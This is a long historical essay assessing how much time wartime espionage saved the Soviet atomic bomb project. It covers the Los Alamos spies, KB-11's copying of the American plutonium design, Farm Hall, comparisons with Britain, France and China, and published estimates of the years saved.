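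If the Soviet Union had ordered its graphite only after reading the Smyth Report in August 1945, and production had again taken sixteen months to start, it would have begun in December 1946, the month the experimental reactor started up. The reactor would have been late, probably by months rather than years, because workers would still have had to make and stack all the blocks. With the crash programme's money, the graphite might have come sooner. Uranium would have been no more plentiful, and the project did not have enough uranium metal for the reactor until November 1946.

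Soviet physicists might also have thought of plutonium on their own before the Smyth Report described it. They had the necessary American articles, and Kurchatov needed only a few hints to see what followed from them. But the articles had been available since 1940, and he seems not to have drawn the conclusion until he saw the intelligence. The invasion explains much of this delay, but not all of it. If, for example, he would otherwise have had the idea by early 1944, the hints gave him a lead of about a year, though he could do little with it.

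For these reasons, two years is better seen as an upper limit on the time saved by the early news of plutonium. The saving was more likely several months, or perhaps as much as a year if the chemistry and graphite work would have been slow to repeat.

Without any wartime espionage, the Soviet project would have lost more time than without the hints about plutonium alone. Stalin set up Kurchatov's laboratory largely because of intelligence, so there might otherwise have been no team in August 1945 with a plan ready for the new money. Kurchatov, Khariton and Flerov would still have been available, and they could have read the Smyth Report, but they would first have had to recruit colleagues and agree on a programme.

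The estimate also depends on the American decision to publish the Smyth Report. Without it, the Soviet Union could not have relied on learning in August 1945 that plutonium worked, and the spies' early information would have been worth more. Even with that information, Kurchatov had no working design for a plutonium bomb in 1943.

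## Espionage and the design of the first bomb

In 1943 there was not yet a working plutonium bomb design for spies to steal. The Americans developed one at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and tested it in July 1945. At least four people at the laboratory passed information to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the American one. It is less clear that copying the design sped up the Soviet bomb.

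### Four sources at Los Alamos

Fuchs moved from New York to Los Alamos in 1944. As a theoretical physicist, he understood how the whole bomb worked. In June 1945, a month before the American test, he gave his Soviet contacts a sketch and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, according to The Independent. In September he told his courier, the American chemist Harry Gold, how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and described ideas for better bombs. Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb in October, according to the online history *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Los Alamos National Laboratory still regards Fuchs as by far the most damaging of its wartime spies.

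Theodore Hall was 19 when he offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that Moscow gave Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, the codename MLAD, meaning "youngster", which hinted at his identity. David Greenglass, an army machinist, knew far less physics than Fuchs or Hall, but he worked on parts for the bomb. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran the network of engineers.

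The fourth source, Oscar Seborer, was unknown to the public for about 70 years, until *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified him from FBI files. An associate claimed that Seborer gave the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb" (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*). No single formula would be enough to build a bomb, and in 2019 Klehr and Haynes were still waiting for files that might show what he knew. Seborer moved to the Soviet Union in 1951 and died in Moscow in 2015.

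| Source | Position at Los Alamos | Topics he reported on | Publicly known since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist in the British mission | Plutonium's properties, the plutonium bomb, production rates, ideas for later bombs | 1950 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Parts of the plutonium bomb | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist | Implosion, isotope separation | 1995 |
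| Oscar Seborer | Army technician | Bomb design, details unknown | 2019 |

In the early 1990s, before Seborer was identified, historians found clues to a false fourth spy in the memoirs of KGB officers. Live Science reports that the clues were Russian misinformation meant to protect a real agent, which is a good reason to treat intelligence veterans' stories about the bomb with some care.

### Why a second source mattered

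Beria distrusted his own scientists as well as his spies. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History about Beria's visit to the plant that made plutonium metal, where the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov showed him a piece. When Beria asked how he could know it was plutonium, Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was. Beria replied that someone could have heated it. Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it did not cool down, but Beria walked off. After the 1949 test, Beria drove over to a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked whether the two explosions had looked alike.

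Because Beria was so suspicious, a second source was very useful to him, provided it was independent of the first. Suppose he thought any one agent had a one-in-five chance of unknowingly passing on false papers from American counterintelligence. If the two agents were unconnected, the chance that both sets of papers were false would be one in 25. But if a single American operation controlled what both agents saw, the chance would still be close to one in five, because the Americans could plant the same false design with both.

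Fuchs and Hall were fairly close to independent sources. They did different jobs and used different couriers, and neither seems to have known that the other was a spy. Greenglass was a weaker check on Fuchs because they shared a courier, Gold.

Even two honest, independent spies could both repeat a mistake that their colleagues at Los Alamos had made. The American test and the bombing of Nagasaki removed most of that worry by showing that the plutonium bomb worked, which made the stolen design more valuable.

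The hydrogen bomb is a useful comparison because Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for it, which nobody had shown to work. Holloway (1996), in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, draws on research by the Russian weapons physicist German Goncharov, who had access to the presidential archive. American secrets prompted Soviet interest in the weapon, but Soviet physicists tried in vain until early 1954 to turn the main American idea into a practical bomb. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theorists at Los Alamos, wrote in 1952 that American work had by 1950 shown every important point of the original programme to be wrong. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, used a different design by Andrei Sakharov.

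### The warning about plutonium

Fuchs's most valuable information may have been that reactor-made plutonium undergoes spontaneous fission, the unprompted splitting that Flerov and Petrzhak had found in uranium. The neutrons released can start the chain reaction before the bomb is fully assembled, and most of the explosive force is then lost. A gun-type bomb assembles too slowly to prevent this. The Americans discovered the problem in 1944, when the first reactor-made samples reached Los Alamos, and had to reorganise the laboratory around implosion.

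According to Holloway, the problem was totally new to the Soviets. Since they knew of the effect in uranium, they would surely have looked for it in plutonium eventually. But their first reactor started only in December 1946, and they could hardly have made good measurements before 1947. By then they might have spent a year or more designing a plutonium gun.

A warning like this is easy to pass on, and Kurchatov could have started work on implosion as insurance even if he wasn't sure that Fuchs was right. Reed and Kramish mention another early warning, about the poisoning effect that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. The Soviet production reactor had enough margin to overcome the effect when it started in 1948. If this secret warning came before the Smyth Report, Kurchatov would have learned little from the sentence that Groves deleted.

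### KB-11 and the decision to copy

KB-11 opened in 1946 at Sarov, a monastery town about 250 miles east of Moscow. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, KB-11's first laboratories occupied the monastery's churches and living quarters until prisoners from a nearby camp put up new buildings. People nicknamed the site "Los Arzamas", after Los Alamos and the nearby city of Arzamas. Khariton was KB-11's scientific head from the start until 1992, when he was 88.

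The Soviet Council of Ministers (1946) gave KB-11 its assignment on 21 June, within a few months of the bureau's founding. The resolution, which calls the bomb a "jet engine", ordered one version using "heavy fuel" (plutonium) and another using "light fuel" (uranium-235). According to the archive's summary, these were to be counterparts of the American plutonium bomb and the gun-type bomb dropped on Hiroshima, so the plan was already to reproduce both American designs.

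Khariton and Pavel Zernov, who ran the bureau, had ten days, until 1 July, to write the technical requirements for both bombs. That was very little time if they did not already know what they were building. They had helped to draft the plan, so they may have started early, but the deadline still suggests that they had the American designs in mind.

The resolution also divided work among outside organisations. The Ministry of Agricultural Machine Building, which in practice made munitions, got much of the work on the plutonium bomb. An armaments plant was to design the gun, and a tank factory in Chelyabinsk and Semyonov's institute in Moscow also had tasks. KB-11 got a library of up to 5,000 scientific and technical books and 5,000 dollars for subscriptions, so its staff were evidently expected to read published work as well as stolen papers.

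Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to build one quickly. Reed and Kramish write that the designers resented relying on a stolen design but would have been executed if they failed. Soviet scientists later told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, then used the same list to hand out honours when it succeeded. Nobody has found the list, and Holloway doubts that it existed.

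Copying would have made sense even if the designers had not been afraid. Reed and Kramish say that by the end of June 1949 the Soviet Union had just enough plutonium for its first bomb. A failed test would have used it up, and Khariton would have had to wait for more before trying again. He could therefore accept a bomb that was larger and less efficient than necessary, as long as it was likely to work.

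RDS-1 was probably not an exact copy. Holloway points out that an exact copy would have been more expensive, presumably because Soviet factories would have had to match American parts and materials even where their own would have worked.

### Kapitsa's case for a Soviet path

Kapitsa argued against this approach in late 1945, while he was still on the Special Committee. He wrote to Stalin that Beria knew no physics and was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score.

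Kapitsa also objected to repeating everything the Americans had done. He thought their approach was too slow and too expensive for a country as poor as the Soviet Union, and that Soviet scientists should look for a cheaper one of their own. It is unclear how much of Fuchs's material he had seen. Wikipedia's *Igor Kurchatov* describes both Kapitsa and Beria as in conflict with Kurchatov over his reliance on Fuchs's data, but this is thin evidence, and Beria went on to supervise the copying.

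The later success of centrifuges shows that Kapitsa had a stronger case about the plants, which took most of the money, than about the bomb itself. But a government that chose centrifuges in 1945 would have been betting on a method the Americans had given up.

An original bomb design would have cost less than an original plant, but it would also have saved less money, and its failure could have wasted the plutonium. Kapitsa was proposing a cheaper but riskier approach, while Stalin wanted to spend more to reduce the risk. Stalin let Kapitsa leave the Special Committee in December 1945, and in January he told Kurchatov not to look for cheap methods. That instruction sounds like an answer to Kapitsa, although Kurchatov did not describe it as one in his notes.

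### Did checking cancel the time saved?

KB-11 could not simply build the bomb from Fuchs's description. As with the intelligence on reactors, teams had to repeat the work themselves. According to Reed and Kramish, this included finding out what happens during an implosion, measuring the explosives, and learning how materials that nobody in the country had handled before behave under pressure. Wellerstein thinks it is very hard to say how much time or effort espionage saved, because the Soviets redid all the work independently.

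In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Michael Gordin leaves open whether espionage saved the Soviet Union any time at all, because its scientists checked and adapted the spies' information so laboriously. But he accepts that the Soviets "surely saved much uncertainty".

But checking a design should be easier than inventing one. Suppose only one of ten plausible designs works, and each takes six weeks to test. Finding the right one would take about 33 weeks on average, while checking a stolen copy of it would take six. The stolen copy saves a much smaller share of the total if most of the time goes on work needed either way, such as building instruments and training staff. KB-11 had to do a lot of this work in 1946, so Gordin may be closer to the truth about its first year or two than about the project as a whole.

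A stolen design can also save time by making the design work more predictable, because the bomb cannot be built until both the design and the plutonium are ready. Suppose the plutonium takes four years. Checking a stolen design always takes four years, while an original design is equally likely to take three, four or five. Both designs take four years on average, but the bomb is always ready after four years with the stolen design and after an average of four years and four months with the original one. This is because an original design finished in three years still has to wait for the plutonium, while one that takes five years delays the bomb by a year.

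Confidence in the design may also have let the government prepare for production early. On 3 March 1949, almost six months before the test, Stalin approved a factory to build twenty bombs a year. But he had approved many other expensive parts of the project in a hurry, so this decision may not reflect confidence in the design. The copied design did not bring quick results here either. Reed and Kramish report that the factory's first three bombs passed inspection only in December 1951, when a better Soviet design already existed.

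### What the papers could not carry

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that bomb-making depends on the tacit knowledge of the people who do it. They say that if all designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing than copying them.

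Physicists underestimated this kind of knowledge from the start. The Independent reports that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

The Soviet Union had the same trouble with plutonium metal. At the 1996 veterans' conference in Dubna, Barkovsky listed making weapon parts among the things that were almost impossible to steal. At Combine No. 817, plutonium caught fire and scattered as dust through the building. The chemist Liya Sokhina remembered collecting it from the rafters with a broom and a bag, without a mask or gloves. She said only 40 per cent of the metal made it through fabrication.

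At that rate, the plant needed two and a half times as much plutonium metal as went into the finished parts, less whatever Sokhina and her colleagues could recover. The test couldn't take place until there was enough plutonium, so experienced metalworkers might have brought it forward more than another thousand pages on bomb design would have. Besides inexperience, a shortage of proper equipment and great haste also caused some of the waste.

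The spies could not have supplied this experience. Fuchs was a theorist and had no practice working plutonium. Greenglass was a machinist, but he could pass on only what he could draw, describe or take out of the laboratory, so a Soviet machinist still had to learn the job by doing it.

By repeating measurements that had already been made elsewhere, the staff at KB-11 learned how to make them, a benefit that Gordin's question about time leaves out. They needed those skills to build RDS-1 and, later, to design a better bomb.

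### The 1951 bomb

On 24 September 1951 the Soviet Union tested RDS-2, a plutonium implosion bomb of its own design. It was smaller and lighter than RDS-1, needed less fissile material and was about twice as powerful. The 1946 plan had used the name RDS-2 for a uranium gun-type bomb, which the new design had since replaced.

Lev Altshuler, who had worked on implosion at KB-11, spoke with great pride about RDS-2 at Dubna. Reed and Kramish understood him to mean that Soviet designers could do twice as well as the American original when allowed to use their own technology. The test also supports *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) against the intelligence veterans, at least on the designers' ability, because people who could only copy would not have produced RDS-2.

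RDS-2 does not show that the first Soviet bomb would have come in 1951 without the stolen design, because its designers had already built and tested one implosion bomb. They may also have had help from Fuchs, whose report of September 1945 covered ideas for improved bombs, though nobody has shown that RDS-2 used those ideas.

The date of the RDS-2 test could instead overstate how much time espionage saved. Reed and Kramish say that the designers began work on their own weapon once they had RDS-1, which would mean that RDS-2 took about 25 months. KB-11 had 38 months between its assignment and the first test. If the staff had spent all of that time on an original bomb, they might have finished it before the plutonium arrived. But they would have worked more slowly because they were inexperienced, and their first attempt might have failed.

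### The quarrel over credit

Soviet authorities had always said that their scientists built the bomb without help from spies, so the quarrel between physicists and intelligence veterans broke out only around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. Holloway describes the dispute as bitter and thinks that, besides defending institutional pride, Russians were arguing about whether their science had made a real contribution or their country was so backward that it would always have to borrow or steal from the West.

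Khariton blamed the long secrecy, saying in a Moscow lecture quoted in The New York Review of Books, "If there is no truth today, there will be myths tomorrow." Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet spymaster, claimed in a 1994 book that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Szilard had knowingly let Soviet agents copy secret papers. Time, which printed a long excerpt, later reported heated disputes over this claim but treated the Soviet theft of valuable secrets from Los Alamos as beyond doubt.

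The official intelligence service claimed less credit for espionage than some of its veterans did. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* reports its view that Soviet scientists had used foreign information but had done most of the work themselves. The service's deputy head, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, said that an atomic bomb was not a simple device that someone could look at and copy. Barkovsky had supplied unpublished material for *Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993), an article on the role of intelligence. Three years later at Dubna, he denied that espionage had played the most important role but said that it had saved time and brought the first test forward.

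The physicists' testimony is not enough to establish how much espionage helped, because Kurchatov and Khariton hid from colleagues where some of their ideas came from. Several speakers at Dubna insisted they had worked without foreign intelligence, but Reed and Kramish question whether they could have known. Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian at Harvard, told The New York Times after the discovery of Seborer's spying that espionage had helped Soviet scientists "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge".

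Barkovsky's two statements are consistent, because the share of credit espionage deserves for the bomb doesn't determine how much time it saved. Soviet scientists and engineers could have done nine-tenths of the work, and espionage could still have saved them a year by supplying the rest.

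## Other programmes that knew a bomb was possible

Britain, France and China also tested atomic bombs after Hiroshima, and historians know of no spies like Fuchs working for any of them inside the American project. All three knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, so their timetables give some idea of how quickly a country with that knowledge could build one without stolen documents. Ten German scientists, who were prisoners in an English country house when the bomb fell, had very little information beyond the news that it had worked.

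### Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held the ten German scientists at Farm Hall, near Cambridge, and listened to them through hidden microphones. Nine had worked on uranium during the war. The most influential was Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the theory of fission and reactors. Shortly before dinner on 6 August the British officer in charge told Otto Hahn, the discoverer of fission, that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. Hahn was so distraught that he needed a good deal of alcohol before he could go down and tell the others.

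The German physicists held at Farm Hall at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. In German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, Hahn says he had thought such a bomb was another twenty years away. According to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a 2024 history of the German project, Heisenberg asked whether the report had mentioned uranium. It had not, so he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and that the story came from some American dilettante. The group accepted the news only after hearing the nine o'clock bulletin for themselves.

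Heisenberg's first estimates of how much uranium-235 the Americans had needed differed by a factor of a hundred, and Hahn asked why his figure was now so much higher than before. Later that evening Heisenberg admitted that he had never done the calculation, because he had never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. He then tried it and got an answer that was far too high. Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, also found an arithmetical error, but they think it hardly matters, since his method had little to do with how a bomb works.

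On 14 August Heisenberg gave the other detained German scientists a lecture with a much better account of the bomb. The New York Review of Books calls this calculation correct and its result reasonably close, and Physics World calls it a very good estimate. Walker says it was better but still not accurate. All three accept that he had improved a great deal in eight days, after not trying during five years of war.

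The news gave him a reason to work out how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. While he thought the pure isotope was unobtainable, the amount had no practical interest. A demonstration can therefore change what scientists work on, as well as what governments will pay for. Soviet physicists had less to gain in this way, because Zeldovich and Khariton had made their estimate before the German invasion, and by August 1945 Kurchatov also had Fuchs's reports.

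Heisenberg also knew more than the bare fact that the bomb existed. The broadcasts had given its cost, and he had a week's newspapers to read and colleagues to argue with. Walker thinks the confusion of the first evening came less from ignorance of physics than from lack of information and a desperate wish not to have been outdone. If he is right, part of the improvement was recovery from shock. According to the New York Review of Books, German Army Ordnance had also been using a working figure for the critical mass, which Heisenberg seems not to have known but might have learned years earlier in a better-run project.

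Within hours the prisoners were guessing how the Americans had done it. Paul Harteck, a physical chemist, suggested enormous numbers of mass spectrographs (instruments that sort atoms by weight), and Karl Wirtz bet on diffusion. The Americans had used both principles. Several of the Germans also wondered about an explosive made in a reactor. Wirtz thought this unlikely and Hahn did not believe it, but the bomb dropped on Nagasaki three days later used plutonium, which is made in a reactor. From the news alone they could tell that some method worked but not which one, so a Follower in their position would have had to try several. The Smyth Report revealed which methods had worked less than a week later.

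The Germans may have understood the role of fast neutrons better than historians think. Ord thinks their project never considered a bomb that runs on them, but Heisenberg told Hahn that first evening that he had always known a bomb would need them. He could have been claiming in hindsight to have known this. Bernstein and Cassidy, who are otherwise hard on him, say he clearly understood the difference between a reactor and a bomb.

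Beyond such general principles, they find, the Germans had not seriously investigated the details and had left all the hard problems unsolved. The Germans could not make up for that with a week of thought. Cameron Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's book in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, writes that the Germans came nowhere close to a weapon and blames poor coordination, low priority and limited resources, among other things.

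The prisoners talked a lot about resources. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Erich Bagge, one of the younger physicists, said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, all the physicists would have had their heads cut off. Proof that a bomb worked would have removed much of this fear, as it seems to have done in Moscow. But Germany had no government left to ask in August 1945, so Farm Hall shows only how the news affected experts, not how much it would have sped up a project.

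They also judged poorly how soon another country would build a bomb. Wirtz and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a theorist close to Heisenberg, agreed that the Russians would need at least ten years. Heisenberg was less sure. He thought the Soviet Union had good physicists and that little besides separating isotopes would be difficult. The Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb four years later.

Historians have only incomplete transcripts. The British reused the discs after transcribing them, wrote down only what seemed important and kept nearly all of it only in English translation, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022). The gaps affect the long debate over whether the Germans had wanted a bomb more than the account of what they knew, because the British were mainly interested in the technical talk. Some writers have argued that Heisenberg understood more than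 he let on, even to Hahn. Bernstein and Cassidy call this absurd, and Heisenberg had earlier laughed at the suggestion that the house might have microphones.

### Britain, France and China

British ministers decided to build a bomb in January 1947. William Penney, who led the design work, and several of his colleagues had worked at Los Alamos. American law ended nearly all cooperation in 1946, but they still had the knowledge they had gained there. Fuchs was also back in Britain, working at its atomic research centre until his arrest in 1950. Britain's own staff therefore lawfully knew much of what the Soviet Union had obtained by espionage, and they had some of the tacit knowledge that spies could not supply.

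| Country | Decision | First test | Years between | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.0 | Espionage, the Smyth Report, German uranium and specialists |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5.7 | Veterans of Los Alamos, the Smyth Report |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5.1 | Scientists who had worked on the wartime project in Canada, the Smyth Report |
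| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9.8 | Soviet plants, training and advisers until 1959–60, the Smyth Report |

Britain's programme casts some doubt on the idea that the stolen design set the pace of the Soviet project. Britain knew at least as much about the American bomb as the Soviet Union did, but took nearly two years longer to build its own. Its first production reactor started only in October 1950, so plutonium came late there as well. The Soviet Union was probably faster because it put far more people and a far larger share of its economy into the work. Britain was poor after the war but not in ruins, and it had less reason to hurry because it had an ally with atomic bombs.

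The comparison shows only that a country could have knowledge of the design and still not build a bomb quickly. Britain might have taken even longer without that knowledge.

France knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible, but it took nine years to make anything like a decision to build one. It founded an atomic energy commission in October 1945. The commission's first scientific head, Frédéric Joliot, was a communist who opposed making weapons, and the governments of the time were preoccupied with rebuilding the country and fighting colonial wars. For most of those nine years, France apparently did not want a bomb badly enough to act on the proof that one could work.

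The French case also shows how much the comparison depends on the starting date. The table counts from a meeting of ministers and officials in December 1954, which many histories treat as the start of the weapons programme. The formal order for a test came only in April 1958. France took less than two years from that order, the fastest of the four, but more than fourteen from the founding of its commission. Neither figure measures the work fairly, because French engineers had built reactors and produced plutonium before any prime minister ordered a bomb.

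The other dates are nearly as debatable. Britain decided in December 1945 to build a reactor for plutonium, and counting from then would raise its total to almost seven years. Counting from Stalin's directive of September 1942 would also make the Soviet total almost seven years, and the Soviet lead over Britain would disappear. August 1945, when industrial work began in earnest, is the better Soviet date, but the same standard could justify a British date earlier than January 1947.

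China had the most direct help and took the longest. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised it a sample bomb and technical documents, but it broke the promise in 1959 and withdrew its advisers in 1960. By then Soviet engineers had helped to design and equip an enrichment plant. The Chinese finished the plant themselves and tested a bomb in 1964. China was much poorer than the other three and had far less industry. Its timetable is also weak evidence of what a country can do without espionage, because some of the Soviet advice presumably came from what Fuchs and others had stolen.

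The gaps between the four countries' times do not show how much time espionage saved, because there are so few countries and they differ in so many ways. The Soviet Union was about a year faster than France and nearly six years faster than China, but nobody would attribute both gaps to spies. The table also cannot show how much the Demonstration helped, because all four countries had it. Measuring that would require a country that built a bomb without knowing that it could work.

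Only the United States built a bomb without knowing that one was possible, and it needed six and a half years from the discovery of fission. It is a poor control because it was much richer than any of the Followers and was fighting a war. It does show that a government can commit to building a bomb without proof if it is frightened enough. Walker finds it difficult to imagine the Americans spending so much without credible reports of a German project, and equally difficult to imagine a comparable Soviet effort without the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima. In the simple model used earlier, fear of a German bomb raised the value of an American one enough to offset the doubt about whether it would work.

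### The hydrogen bomb and its fallout

The hydrogen bomb gives a second set of followers, countries that built a weapon after another country had tested one. It uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The United States tested its first full-scale device, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a fusion device on 12 August 1953, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) puts its force at almost half a million tons of TNT.

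Whether that device counts as a hydrogen bomb is disputed. History News Network's *A Hydrogen Bomb by Any Other Name* recounts that American laboratories collected its radioactive remains and passed the results to a panel under Hans Bethe, which objected to calling it a hydrogen bomb. In November 1955, three years after Mike, the Soviet Union first tested a bomb that worked on the same principle as the later American ones.

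Bethe's panel could judge a bomb it had never seen by analysing its fallout. An intense burst of neutrons turns heavy atoms in the device into isotopes that hardly exist in nature. The mixture depends on conditions inside the explosion, so a good laboratory can infer some of those conditions from the debris. The debris from Mike was so unusual that American scientists discovered two new elements in it, einsteinium and fermium.

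Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argue that other countries may have learned the secret of the American hydrogen bomb design by analysing debris from the Mike test. The debris could have shown that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed, which Bethe called "the key to the whole business". Hirsch and Mathews rule out Fuchs as the source because he knew only the early, mistaken ideas. According to Bethe, the Americans had reached the successful design through "a series of accidents", and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. If the debris did reveal the design, an atmospheric test would give rivals a sample to study as well as proof that the device works.

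Some American advisers had worried about this beforehand. Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, wanted to delay the Mike test. Bush later testified that he was sure the Soviets would benefit from it. He had headed the panel that reviewed the debris of the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949, and the panel had learned a good deal about the bomb's type and how the Soviets had made it. He had also hoped to use a delay to seek an agreement with Moscow to hold no more such tests, which would have been easy to police because debris would reveal a violation.

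Hirsch and Mathews asked Bethe whether the Soviets would have needed about three years to study the fallout and build their own bomb, and he agreed entirely. The timing is weak evidence that the Soviets learned from the fallout, because they could also have taken three years if they had worked out the design themselves or heard of it from a spy. Bethe thought the fallout explanation was probably true but said he could not prove it.

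The evidence for Britain is better. The United States regularly gave the British debris from Soviet tests to get their opinion on it. Bethe says that in 1960 the British told him they had found the key to the hydrogen bomb in debris from the Soviet test of 1955. Britain had wanted to impress Washington with its own achievements to restart cooperation on nuclear weapons, but RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy* notes that it had already achieved this in 1958, so by 1960 it had less reason to exaggerate. Still, the claim rests on Bethe's memory, nearly thirty years later, of what others had told him.

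Bethe also thought the British had needed about as long to build their bomb as the Soviets had after Mike. That is hard to check because accounts disagree about when Britain first tested a hydrogen bomb. Many histories date the first test to November 1957, only two years after the Soviet test, but the London Review of Books article *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* claims that none of Britain's four tests that year was of a hydrogen bomb in the modern sense.

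The Soviet designers have denied that they learned the idea from fallout. In 1991 a Soviet physics journal printed a translation of Hirsch and Mathews's article, hoping that the country's weapons developers would respond. Five years later it received a reply from Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996). Another account from the same weapons institute, *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), accepts that espionage aided the early theoretical work but says that many important ideas were independent. The designers' reputations were at stake here, as in the dispute over the atomic bomb.

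The dates give them some support. Soviet scientists made their first comprehensive study of radioactive dust from the atmosphere only between March and June 1954, well over a year after Mike, so they may have been unable to learn much from the 1952 debris. But they made that study partly to find out what kinds of bomb the Americans were testing in the Marshall Islands that spring, and Soviet physicists gave up on the old American idea in early 1954. Fallout from the 1954 tests could therefore have helped them even if fallout from Mike did not. They would have had about a year and a half to turn what they learned into a bomb, though nobody has shown that this happened.

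Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman have proposed a different source, an unidentified spy at Los Alamos. Historians call their case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008).

France and China complicate the argument about fallout. France took eight and a half years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, in 1968. Bethe said that the French collected fallout on the ground, which works less well than collecting it from the air, and that the Americans gave them none. This would fit the idea that a later programme without good fallout samples is slow. But China went from one bomb to the other in two years and eight months, and tested its hydrogen bomb a year before France. Bethe said he could not explain this. If the Chinese found the design on their own, it was easier to find than he thought,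 and a Soviet discovery without fallout or spies would be less of a coincidence.

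## How many years each factor saved

Comparing countries cannot isolate the effect of espionage, so historians and officials have mostly asked when the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb if its spies had brought back nothing. Most who give a figure estimate that espionage saved one to three years, though only some of them give reasons for their estimate.

### Estimates of the time espionage saved

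Holloway's estimate has the most research behind it. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) he writes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies a saving of 16 to 40 months. He cites the country's strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, its competent engineers, and the good start it got from its research of 1939–41. These are good reasons to think that Soviet scientists would have succeeded without spies, but they don't establish when. Holloway credits the dates to "the best estimates", so they are best treated as an expert's guess.

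Rhodes bases his figure of about two years on the early news of plutonium, which probably saved less time than that. But the figure mostly leaves out the stolen bomb design, so it could still be about right for espionage as a whole.

In April 1951, the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* that four men had advanced the Soviet programme by 18 months "as a minimum". The four were Fuchs, May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked on reactors in Canada and fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950. The staff had no proof that Pontecorvo had spied before he left, but ranked him the second most damaging of the four. They reasoned that Fuchs knew more about uranium-235 than about plutonium, so Moscow would have needed someone else to explain reactors.

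The staff gave two reasons for their estimate. The first was that the spies had let the Soviet Union avoid false leads. The Americans had built three uranium-235 plants, each using a different process, and after the war relied almost entirely on gaseous diffusion, the process Fuchs knew. The second was that the staff thought the American programme would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951 if the United States had known early in the war what Moscow had learned from spies by the end of 1945.

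The argument about false leads doesn't fit the first Soviet bomb. RDS-1 used plutonium, and the Soviet Union still went on to build both a diffusion plant and an electromagnetic one. In the comparison with the American project, the staff credited spies with some of the time saved by proof that a bomb worked. Moscow had that proof by the end of 1945, and the American government would surely have spent more money sooner if it had known early in the war that a bomb would work. The staff also knew little about how the Soviet project had gone, and their estimate of 18 months was for the progress of the whole programme, including its stock of bombs. They had reasons to believe that espionage had saved time, but the number was close to a guess.

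Khariton knew better than almost anyone how much time the stolen design saved, but he and Smirnov wrote mainly about who deserved the credit. Their case for the physicists could be right whether the design saved three years or none. Khariton's decision to copy the American design is better evidence of the time saved, since he presumably expected copying to save time, or at least to remove the risk of a long delay.

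Gordin argues that checking the stolen material may have used up whatever time it saved, but he gives no figure. Ord reports that people often estimate the saving at one to two years, but he gives no argument for that estimate and adds that nobody can know for sure. In an article about Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann, Bernstein (2010) says that the details Fuchs gave the Soviets in 1945 "certainly speeded up their development by years", without explaining how many or why.

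| Author | Date | Time saved by espionage | Basis | Reasoned or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | 1951 | At least 1.5 years | False leads avoided; comparison with the American project | Reasons for a saving, but a guess at its size |
| Khariton and Smirnov | 1993 | No figure | Soviet physicists did the work | An argument about credit |
| Holloway | 1994 | 1.3 to 3.3 years | Strength of Soviet science and engineering | An expert's guess |
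| Rhodes | 1995 | About 2 years | Earlier knowledge of plutonium | Reasoned, though the premise is doubtful |
| Gordin | 2009 | Possibly none | Time spent checking the material | Reasoned, without a figure |
| Ord | 2022 | 1 to 2 years | Common estimates | Reported from others |

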